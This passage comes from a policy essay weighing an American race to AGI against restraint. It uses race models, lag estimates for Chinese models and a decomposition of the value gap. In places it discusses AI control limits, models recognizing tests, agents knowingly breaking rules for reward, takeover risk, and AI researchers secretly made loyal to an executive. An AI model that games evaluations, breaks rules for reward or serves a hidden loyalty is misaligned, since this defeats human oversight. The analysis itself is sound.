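The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. Adding teams or enmity makes every team less careful. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows every capability |
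|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.15 | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ (the importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks with safety in this version, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

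Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know least about who is ahead. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind is tempted to take risks. This finding is compatible with sharing safety research, because knowing how to make AI safe would help every team. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that hiding capabilities can undermine the trust that an agreement requires.

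A Manhattan Project for AGI would merge the leading American companies, which would lower the risk in the model by reducing the number of teams. But a project meant to defeat China would probably also increase enmity, which raises the risk. In the table's last column, going from five teams to two at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the risk from 45 to 23 percent. If enmity also rises to 1, the risk falls only to 42 percent.

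The model also suggests that the value gap and the added risk are linked. A large gap makes coming first more valuable, but if American and Chinese developers each think the other's victory would be terrible, each will accept more danger to prevent it.

The percentages mean little, since nobody has measured μ. In the model, the teams also choose a safety level once and learn nothing afterward, and no government can enforce a minimum. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, adds economic growth to a two-team version. In one example, humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving if the teams are closely matched and a 67 percent chance if a single benevolent planner sets the pace. That planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for wealth, which is a reason not to read such results as forecasts.

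Moderate danger also deserves attention because, in Currie's model, that is where survival is least likely. People use slightly dangerous AI fairly safely and hold back from very dangerous AI. This finding is about total risk, not the risk that racing adds, and it holds only because both teams in the model know how dangerous the technology is.

### Does racing help or hurt safety research?

Supporters of racing generally expect safety research to make the race survivable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research is useful only to a developer that can stop. They borrow a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's most capable system stays below the level of capability the company can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, and tests show when the system is about to exceed it. The company then has to slow down. If competition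 makes that impossible, the company gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

This applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of AI progress, and audits that look for hidden aims. It also applies to AI control, restricting and monitoring a system closely enough that it can do useful work even if it is misaligned. Most researchers expect control to work only up to some level of capability, and a developer who cannot stop will go past that level.

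The argument is strongest against a race with no pauses. Aschenbrenner's plan includes a pause, and if the United States did pause, it would keep much of the benefit of its tests. It is less clear that it would. A government that had spent years telling companies, voters and generals that every month mattered might find it hard to stop when its lead seemed most valuable. One pause might also not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI could be safe and a more powerful successor misaligned.

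The main reply is that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones that exist. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, so slowing AI development also delays the systems that safety researchers most need to study. Better models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, and Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people oversee other AI.

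The first half of this reply is weak, because a slower developer still gets the same models and has longer to study each one before the next arrives. The second half is stronger, because it affects when a delay is most useful. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months save most of its delay for the point when AI could take over nearly all AI research, including safety work. If AI triples researchers' output by then, they could do as much work in a six-month pause as in 18 months today. A developer that times its restraint well might therefore look like it is racing until shortly before that point.

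Waiting to pause is also dangerous, because control might fail before the company reaches that point and people may be unable to check research as fast as the AI produces it. Even for a responsible company that follows this plan, the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", and it predicts that real companies will behave less reasonably. The roadmap is a set of rough working notes, and other researchers are more hopeful. But if the notes are right, a late pause reduces the danger of racing but doesn't come close to removing it.

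### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic had strong rivals and was under no government order when it withheld its Mythos model, a decision the Forecasting Research Institute describes as voluntary. This counts against the most pessimistic view of competition.

However, the sacrifice may have been small. By mid-June Anthropic had released a model called Mythos 5. A company that withholds a product may also still use it internally, where an intelligence explosion would take place. And a company that withholds a model because it is too capable might not do the same over ambiguous signs of misalignment. The episode shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model under today's level of competition, but it doesn't show what the company would do if Washington were pressing it to beat China and the country might lose its lead because of the delay.

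A developer also needs reliable tests to know when to stop, but test results are harder to trust when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model as evidence that leading systems can often recognize tests.

A model can recognize a test without having a wrong aim. This ability still raises the estimate of m under both policies, because it would make a misaligned model harder to catch. Whether it also raises the risk added by racing depends on what developers could do with more time. If another year of work would produce tests that models could not recognize, skipping that work adds risk. If no such tests are possible, the danger is greater, but a delay of a few months does little to reduce it.

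Rendall and colleagues also cite investigations, published in August 2026, of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident shows that a leading developer could not reliably make its current systems obey, but it gives little evidence about whether a less hurried developer would have done better.

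Together, the hacking incident and the problem with tests make it less likely that alignment is nearly easy. They increase the risk added by racing to the extent that they make the middling case more likely. They are much less useful for dividing the remaining probability between the middling and nearly hopeless cases.

### Estimating the added risk

The estimates below multiply the chance that alignment is of middling difficulty by the chance that, in that case, racing would end in catastrophe and restraint would not. But racing lowers the risk if Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones, because it makes China less likely to come first, so the estimates subtract that reduction. They assume, as in the illustrative case, that racing raises the chance of an American win by 35 percentage points.

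| | Favorable to racing | Middle | Unfavorable to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is of middling difficulty | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that only restraint would then avoid catastrophe | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Risk added by hurried safety work | +1 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Extra risk if China is first | 10 points | 4 points | 0 |
| Risk avoided because China is first less often | −3.5 | −1.4 | 0 |
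| **Added risk of misalignment catastrophe** | **−2.5** | **+3.1** | **+12.5** |

The 25 percent in the last column is the peak from the earlier calculation, in which restraint doubles the time for safety work. The middle column uses 15 percent because many delays would add less time than that and a racing United States might still pause. The figures for hurried work are net of whatever researchers gain from having better models sooner.

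The assumptions in the favorable column are hard to defend together. The column assumes that American haste hardly matters, because extra care would rarely solve the alignment problem, but that Chinese carelessness matters a great deal. Someone who thinks care makes little difference should apply that to both countries, which brings the added risk close to zero. At the other end, 12.5 points is more than the entire 10 percent risk that the median expert in 2026 gave for a deadly AI catastrophe with rapid progress, so it fits only the views of people more pessimistic than that. A defensible range is therefore about zero to 10 points, with 3 as a middle value.

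The illustrative break-even value of 4.6 points is well inside this range. In the middle column, raising the chance of middling difficulty from 30 to 50 percent increases the added risk from 3.1 to 6.1 points, past the break-even value.

How much risk racing adds also depends on the form of restraint it is compared with, even if alignment seems no harder or easier. Suppose the chance of middling difficulty stays at 30 percent. A short American delay that would prevent catastrophe in only 8 percent of middling cases lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points, but raises it by 1.4 points by making China more likely to come first, so racing adds 1 point. If the alternative is a treaty that provides several years and would prevent catastrophe in 25 percent of middling cases, with China no more likely to come first, racing adds 7.5 points.

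## The size of the American lead and what it buys

A delay hurts the United States less if China is far behind. The lead therefore affects p, the chance that the United States is first, and m, because it limits how many months can go to safety work before China catches up.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements of the American lead compare released models. Analysts rate models on one scale of ability, then check how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

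In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its testers used tasks in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. They estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model solves a task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On this scale, GPT-5.5, the leading American model, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, but they came from public tests that DeepSeek had chosen. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

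The American lead looks much smaller when measured in test scores than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But scores bunch together when a test becomes easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, although V4 was eight months behind overall.

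Two stronger Chinese models came out in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June, level with an American model from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months, though in cybersecurity the lag was about four. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

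Moonshot AI itself concedes in *Kimi K3* that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3's results varied widely by field. The Decoder reports that it came first in a ranking of code for web pages but solved only 39 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some American models score close to 90 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

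The measured lag depends as much on the index as on the model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that heavily weights short programming problems and agent tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch's broader index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that this preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 is good evidence that China has caught up in some kinds of programming, but not that it has caught up in general.

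The newest estimate, however, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Ahmed (2026) made this estimate on November 27 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Unreleased models and computing power

All of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A race depends more on how long China will take to match the best existing American system, even if only its developer can use it. Anthropic's employees had its Mythos Preview model by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and K3 was still well short of it in July. By projecting trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.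 The two fastest-improving Chinese companies might do so in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement.

| Measurement | Made in | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Data to December 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
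| scaling01, time to match Mythos Preview | July 2026 | 8.6 to 11 months |
| Ahmed, possible lag | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

A reasonable range is therefore 4 to 11 months, with 7 as a middle value.

The American advantage in chips looks much larger. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also predicts that computing power will decide the race, but puts China only three to six months behind through 2028.

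These estimates are closer than they look. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each further multiplication by ten is worth the same again, then an advantage of R times is worth

lead in months = (12 to 24) × log₁₀ R

Alexander compares whole countries, but the race is between individual projects. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, with the American share split among rival companies. If China pooled most of its chips in one national project, that project would have about 10 percent of the world's total, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the largest American project. R would then be only 1.5 to 2, and the formula gives a lead of 2 to 7 months. If the United States pooled its chips as well, R would be 5 and the lead would be 8 to 17 months. A Manhattan Project for AGI could therefore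 lengthen the lead even if American chip production did not increase.

### What a six-month slowdown costs

Suppose that both countries work at full speed, and that each one's arrival date at AGI has a standard deviation of four months, meaning that it falls within four months of the expected date about two-thirds of the time. If the two errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 months. Surprises that affect both countries equally, such as AGI turning out to be harder than anyone thought, do not matter because they cancel. The chance that the United States is first is then

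p = Φ((lead − delay) / 5.7)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The table compares no delay with a delay of six months. Its last column gives the longest delay that would still leave the United States 80 percent likely to be first.

| Lead | Chance of being first, racing | Chance after a 6-month delay | Gain from racing | Longest delay at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
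| 3 months | 70% | 30% | 40 points | None |
| 9 months | 94% | 70% | 24 points | 4 months |
| 18 months | 99.9% | 98% | 2 points | 13 months |

A six-month lead gives 86 and 50 percent, almost the same as the 85 and 50 percent in the illustrative case. With the other inputs from that case, racing is better by 0.024 when the lead is 3 months and by 0.001 when it is 9 months. At 18 months, restraint is better by 0.030. The break-even lead is just over 9 months, which is within the range of current estimates, so on these numbers the better option depends on how long the lead actually is.

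Racing also gains little if the United States is far behind. The gain is largest when the lead is half as long as the delay, here three months, and shrinks as the lead gets longer or shorter. If China were a year ahead, racing would raise the American chance of being first from almost zero to 2 percent. With the illustrative inputs, restraint becomes the better policy once China is about four months ahead.

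When the dates are less predictable, a delay matters less if the lead is short and more if it is long. If each country's date has a standard deviation of eight months, racing gains 21, 18 and 9 points in the three rows of the table.

### Chips, copying and theft

The lead depends on decisions that have little to do with safety. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China freely. If those ratios lasted, the lead would be 18 to 36 months without smuggling, 12 to 24 with the usual smuggling, and 4 to 7 with free sales, by the formula above.

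By comparison, Alexander estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. That would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times, shortening the American lead by three to six days. Chip sales therefore matter far more to the lead than laws of this kind. But this argument applies only to mild restraint, because a six-month pause could shorten the lead by up to six months, however many chips the United States has.

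Export controls also become less effective over time. AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing the controls as loosely as it has, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. If the United States slowed down for several years and China did not, the American lead could therefore shrink by more than the length of the slowdown, because China's chips would improve in the meantime.

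Chinese companies can partly make up for a shortage of chips by copying. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, though analysts say this is not the only reason for their progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this kind of training, called distillation, might save a company several times its computing power, but probably not ten times. Copying published ideas also helps, but a company still needs time to work out the details and train a new model. A small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

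Because China copies American work, a slowdown would reduce America's chance of being first by less than the table suggests. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from America through smuggling, distillation and espionage. If half of China's progress depends on new American models, a six-month American delay would also slow China by about three months, whether or not its government wanted to slow down. With a nine-month lead, the United States would then have an 86 percent chance of being first after the delay, instead of 70 percent, and racing would add only 9 points. The effect on China would be smaller if Chinese companies can still learn from older American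 models, since they could keep catching up for some time.

Theft is more dangerous than copying. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals finished weights, but the scenario assumes it never fully closes the gap because it has less computing power. Suppose the United States has a nine-month lead, but there is a 30 percent chance that China steals a model close to AGI and cuts the lead to one month. The risk of theft lowers the chance that the United States reaches AGI first from 94 to 83 percent if it races, and from 70 to 55 percent if it delays six months. Racing's advantage over delay grows from 24 to 28 points, and grows further if the delay gives thieves extra time. Better security would help under both policies, and some safety laws encourage it. California's SB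 53, for instance, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights.

Racing could also speed up China. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence and accept being one or two years behind in models while they put AI into factories, robots and drones. An American crash program could change their minds. If it brought China's arrival forward by three months, a racing United States with a nine-month lead would be 86 percent likely to be first instead of 94 percent, and racing would gain 15 points instead of 24. On the illustrative inputs, that reduction makes restraint the better policy.

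### What would the winner do with a year?

Being first may be worth little if the loser reaches AGI soon afterward. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern challenges supporters of a race to say what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so. It could sabotage China's AI programs by hacking or bombing them. It could share the technology in the hope of placating China. Or it could enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and then watch China deploy AGI too. Gwern suspects that governments would avoid the drastic options and end up with the last one by default.

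The obvious precedent is the atomic bomb, which the United States had for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a preventive nuclear attack, which Gwern says might have worked in theory but was never going to happen. Gwern also rejects the answer that the AGIs will think of something, because any plan they could carry out may be one the government has already refused to consider.

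Aschenbrenner partly answers this by proposing to use the lead to negotiate from strength. The more important reply is that an intelligence explosion could pack many years of progress into that one year. AI Futures Project imagines near-superintelligent systems that enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. Because experiments would still need computing power, progress would be only 25 times as fast. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. If AI only tripled the pace, the same lead would equal nine months.

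Both figures overstate the gap somewhat, because China's slightly weaker models would be speeding up its research too. They also measure progress in AI rather than in weapons, and a country still has to build and test a missile defense. Alexander points out that China may be better at using AI in the physical world. But Epoch AI notes that even if the chip ratio stays the same, companies with more computing power could run more AI researchers and pull further ahead.

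In April 2026 Epoch AI said the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In September its researcher JS Denain said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was more impressed that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding tool every month. By December tilmanr and Schaeffer thought newer evidence pointed to shorter timelines. A large speed-up within a few years is plausible, but the 25-fold figure is an estimate for an extreme case, and nobody has observed a speed-up near that size.

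The size of the speed-up also determines whether the United States could pause for safety and still win. It cannot use the same months both to check its systems and to pull further ahead. If it has a nine-month lead and pauses for six, it has three months left. Those three months might still bring a decisive advantage with a 25-fold speed-up, but probably not with a threefold one. A supporter of racing who promises both a long safety pause and lasting dominance is therefore assuming either a very fast intelligence explosion or a lead much longer than nine months.

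Gwern's question also changes which leads make racing worthwhile. Suppose being first matters only if the United States reaches AGI at least a year before China. The earlier assumptions then give these results:

| Lead | Chance of a year's head start, racing | Chance after a 6-month delay | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 0.4% | 5 points |
| 9 months | 30% | 6% | 24 points |
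| 18 months | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| 30 months | 99.9% | 98% | 2 points |

If a decisive lead takes a year, racing gains little when the American lead is short, because the United States is unlikely to get a year ahead whatever it does, or when the lead is very long, because the United States can slow down and still get a year ahead. Racing also makes it less likely that China gets a year ahead, but only by 5 points when the American lead is 3 months and by less than 1 point in the other rows. If the lead is 7 months, racing gains 32 points for someone who thinks being first by any margin is decisive, and 16 points for someone who thinks it takes a year.

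## How much worse a Chinese-led future would be

A better chance of coming first is valuable only if an American-led future would be better than a Chinese-led one. The formula multiplies the increase in the chance of an American win from racing by the value gap, g. If g is 0.02, even turning certain defeat into certain victory would be worth only 2 points, less than the 3 points of misalignment risk that racing adds on the middle estimate. If g is zero, the length of the lead does not matter, and racing makes sense only if it lowers the other risks, for example because American developers are more careful than Chinese ones.

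People often mix that last reason into their view of a Chinese win. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, an online discussion, one commenter attributes about two-fifths of the badness of a Chinese win to a higher risk of takeover by misaligned AI and three-fifths to a worse far future. Only the three-fifths belongs in g. If a Chinese win would reduce the future's value by a quarter, g would be about 0.15, and the other 0.10 would go into m. Another commenter has heard the same people cite takeover risk on one occasion and a worse far future on another, so we can infer little about people's value gaps from their stated preference for an American win.

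### The parts of the gap

Supporters of racing seldom defend this input separately. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls it the "beneficial US hegemony thesis" and complains that most of the debate takes it for granted. It has several parts. Let d be the chance that the first country to build AGI comes to dominate the others, c the chance that a small group then holds that power and answers to nobody, f the chance that its rule becomes permanent, and h the share of the future's value that such rule would destroy. On a scale where 1 is a future without any such rule, a future led by either country is worth

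1 − d·c·f·h

The value gap compares the two:

g = 1 − (1 − d·c_C·f·h) / (1 − d·c_U·f·h)

Here c_C is the chance of rule by a small group if China dominates, and c_U is the chance if the United States does. The division is needed because the main formula sets the value of an American-led future at 1, even though that future includes some risk of dictatorship.

Suppose d and f are both 50 percent, h is 0.6, c_C is 90 percent and c_U is 30 percent. The Chinese-led future is then worth 0.865 and the American-led one 0.955, so g is 0.094. That is just below the illustrative break-even value of 0.10, so restraint would be slightly better than racing.

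This version assumes that the order of arrival makes no difference unless the winner dominates. Erich Grunewald gives a reason to accept that in the LessWrong discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025). He prefers American development, but points out that the choice is rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often, it is between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting it 3 to 6 months after. In both cases, the Chinese government can use AGI on its own citizens. Repression inside China would then widen the gap between the two futures only if an American victory would end it. Otherwise, it is evidence of how Beijing might treat people elsewhere.

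Which country reaches AGI first could matter even if it doesn't go on to dominate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest recent case for a large gap, argues that the leading country will shape the rules for AI everywhere, and that China's exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. If this influence lowered the future's value by 2 percent whenever China came first without dominating, the sample gap would rise to 0.105, just past break-even.

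### Would the winner dominate?

Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but warns that calling the contest a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* starts from the same premise and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that AGI will keep changing and rivals will copy it, so nobody gains lasting control by reaching it first. If both are right that there is no finish line, d should be fairly low, and the case for a large gap must depend more on influence than on conquest. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of religious certainty and of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrain, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

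Mateusz doubts that even a very large advantage would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have violently driven off everyone who tried to establish contact. He admits that the example is imperfect, because industrial countries have little to gain there. They could take the island by force if they were willing to kill its inhabitants, but they have no way to impose their will that they would find morally acceptable.

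This affects the gap because one government might accept losses that the other would not. If China were more willing to use force, it could dominate in cases where the United States would hold back. Lowering d to 30 percent for the United States and leaving it at 50 percent for China raises the sample gap from 0.094 to 0.11.

Ben, a commenter in Tomás B.'s discussion, suggests the reverse. Americans tend to regard their values as right for everyone, while a Chinese government might think its own values suit China and leave weaker countries alone unless they posed a threat. Mateusz adds that the Communist Party has not clearly stated whether it would pursue AI for world domination, and seems mostly interested in particular applications. With 30 percent for China and 50 percent for the United States, the gap falls to 0.04. JenniferRM, another commenter, cites Beijing's claim on Taiwan and its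 crackdown in Hong Kong as evidence that it would not leave others alone. China considers both places its own, so they are weaker evidence of how it would treat Brazil or France. But a government's present aims are also weak evidence of what it would want once it could have anything.

### What permanent Chinese rule would be like

The argument for a high f starts from Aschenbrenner's point that a dictator with machine soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup. Anthropic adds that such a ruler may no longer need many people to watch and punish everyone else. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control the population on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that use almost infallible lie detection to check each citizen for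 dissent.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies can discover and correct their mistakes. Any values a government locked in forever, even well-meant ones, would probably contain serious errors. His reason for fearing a permanent lock-in therefore does not depend on American values being better.

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) reaches a similar view after rejecting several more familiar ones. OscarD argues that persecution of minorities would be a small part of a future with trillions of people, most of them culturally Han Chinese. A government that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more speech, since it would have less to fear from it, though OscarD is unsure of this because past dictatorships have rarely relaxed even when secure. Superintelligent planners could also avoid disasters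 like the Great Leap Forward. OscarD expects average welfare under Chinese rule to be fairly high.

The loss would be the moral progress that such a society never made. OscarD credits the West with most recent moral progress, such as growing concern for women, minorities and animals, and thinks the best futures will require much more progress. An open society is more likely to find values that nobody holds yet. OscarD blames China's political system rather than its culture, since democratic Taiwan is much more pluralistic than the mainland. If the best possible future is vastly better than a comfortable one, h could be above 0.9 even if nearly everyone under Chinese rule lived well. Someone who thinks comfortable lives are most of what matters might set h to 0.1, which lowers the gap to 0.015 if the other sample values stay the same.

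Some commenters think ordinary people might be better off under Chinese rule. Joseph Chu, replying to OscarD, argues that a party that is still nominally communist is more likely than the owners of American AI companies to share the wealth AI creates, though the party could also keep it. Chu notes that China ranked highest in a 2023 Ipsos happiness survey but only in the middle of the World Happiness Report. Neither ranking is much evidence of what life would be like under a government with superintelligence, and people in a censored country may not answer freely.

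Jackson Wagner gives the most detailed reply to this view in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. Wagner credits Xi with a sincere interest in reducing inequality, but notes that Xi has spoken against "welfarism", by which Xi means generous benefits that make people lazy. In recessions, Xi's government has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving households money to spend. That could change once AI made generous benefits cheap. Wagner thinks the United States could change more than China, because it will hold several elections before anyone locks in the long-term future, and voters who lost their jobs to AI might demand a very different economy.

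How long bad rule lasts matters as much as how bad it is, at least to someone who cares about the distant future. A government with a 1 percent chance of falling each year would last 100 years on average. In a future of 10,000 years, that is 1 percent of the time, so a loss of 0.6 would shrink to 0.006 if a free society followed. For someone who counts only the next 50 years, the same government would last for nearly 80 percent of the period on average, and the loss would be about 0.47. A Chinese-led future would therefore be much worse over the long run only if bad rule were close to permanent, but an ordinary long-lived dictatorship could make it much worse for people alive today.

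### Could power concentrate in the United States?

The gap also depends on what the United States would be like after building AGI, which is what commenters in Tomás B.'s discussion disagree about most. The commenter sanyer argues that superintelligence would destroy democracy from within, because whichever group controlled it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Courts, elections and a free press work only while no group is that strong. Thane Ruthenis expected earlier administrations to keep behaving more or less democratically out of habit, but considers the current one much more willing to test legal limits.

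Grunewald replies in effect that the United States starts with far more protection than China, including voters, judges, journalists and independent organizations that could expose a power grab. Another commenter, mako yass, thinks a company would struggle to keep AGI for itself, since many researchers would have to join an obviously illegal plot and trust one another not to reveal it. But sanyer answers that the researchers might be AI systems, which a chief executive could order to make their successors secretly loyal. Mako yass's argument is therefore strongest while companies still need people to build their systems.

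Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, doubts in a comment on OscarD's essay that the Western model of government will survive AGI, wherever AGI is first built. Dai "may actually slightly prefer" a Chinese-led future, despite the family's history with the party, which implies a value gap, g, slightly below zero. Vladimir Nesov, in the LessWrong discussion, thinks the outcome will be much the same whoever starts an intelligence explosion, mostly because nobody is being careful enough. This also implies a g near zero, although it is partly a view about m.

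These writers don't need to think the two countries are equally democratic today. If c_U rises from 30 to 50 percent while c_C stays at 90, the sample gap falls from 0.094 to 0.065, well below break-even.

Racing could itself raise c_U, the chance that a small group rules in an American-led future. A Manhattan Project for AGI would put the most powerful technology in the world under a few officials and executives, in secret, during what they would call an emergency. Suppose racing raises c_U from 30 to 50 percent, while restraint leaves it at 30. Racing then lowers the value of an American-led future from 0.955 to 0.925 on the scale above, while also making that future more likely. With the illustrative chances of coming first, 85 percent under racing and 50 percent under restraint, the benefit of racing falls from 3.3 points to 0.6. A supporter of racing who fears dictatorship should therefore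 care a great deal about who would control an American project.

### Whose welfare counts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two arguments that often appear together. The first is that racing serves America's national interest. A person can accept it but reject the second, which is that an American victory would be better for the world. The second argument requires comparing how the two countries would treat everyone.

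On a strict national-interest view, only Americans count. Suppose Americans would lose 0.9 of their future's value under permanent rule by a small Chinese group, because foreign rulers would have little reason to share anything with them, and 0.4 under permanent rule by a small American group. With the other sample values unchanged, the gap is 0.18, almost twice the original figure and well above break-even. Anyone who takes this view should also count only Americans when choosing a value for the losses from war.

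An impartial view gives equal weight to everyone, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Most other people live in neither the United States nor China. Tomás B., one of them, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. People in India or Nigeria would lose their self-government whichever of the two dominated the world, so much of that loss is the same in both cases. The remaining difference is how each winner would treat foreigners, and a record of respecting rights at home is only indirect evidence of that.

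An impartial view can still produce a large gap. OscarD, whose view is fairly utilitarian, thinks the difference could be enormous because most of the people who will ever live have not been born. An impartial person who cares mainly about the next few decades has less reason to use a large g.

### Futures worse than extinction

The calculations so far assume that even a bad dictatorship is better than a misalignment catastrophe. Some people think a future could be so full of suffering that extinction would be better. On that view, h can exceed 1, and a small chance of such a future can outweigh everything else in the gap.

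Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of vast suffering if China dominates and a 1 percent chance if the United States does, and that this suffering would be 20 times as bad as a good future would be good. Adding this to the original sample values raises the gap from 0.094 to 0.22. If the two chances are swapped, the gap becomes slightly negative. The verdict therefore depends on which country's chance is one percentage point higher, a difference far too small for anyone to estimate reliably.

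Wei Dai thinks that the belief that some acts and even thoughts deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West than in China, and that a government with superintelligence could build a hell. Wei Dai also thinks separate Western groups might leave with vast computing power and live by their own rules, with nobody to stop them.

David Althaus replied in February 2026 with a survey that points the other way. Althaus and colleagues asked people from several countries whether they would create a system to make people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever, and kept more than 1,000 respondents after removing careless ones. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese answers were less careful even after this screening. Clare Harris, who analyzed the data, replied that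 someone answering at random would rarely have counted as a consistent endorser, because that required several matching answers, including the last of 11 options for how long the punishment should last.

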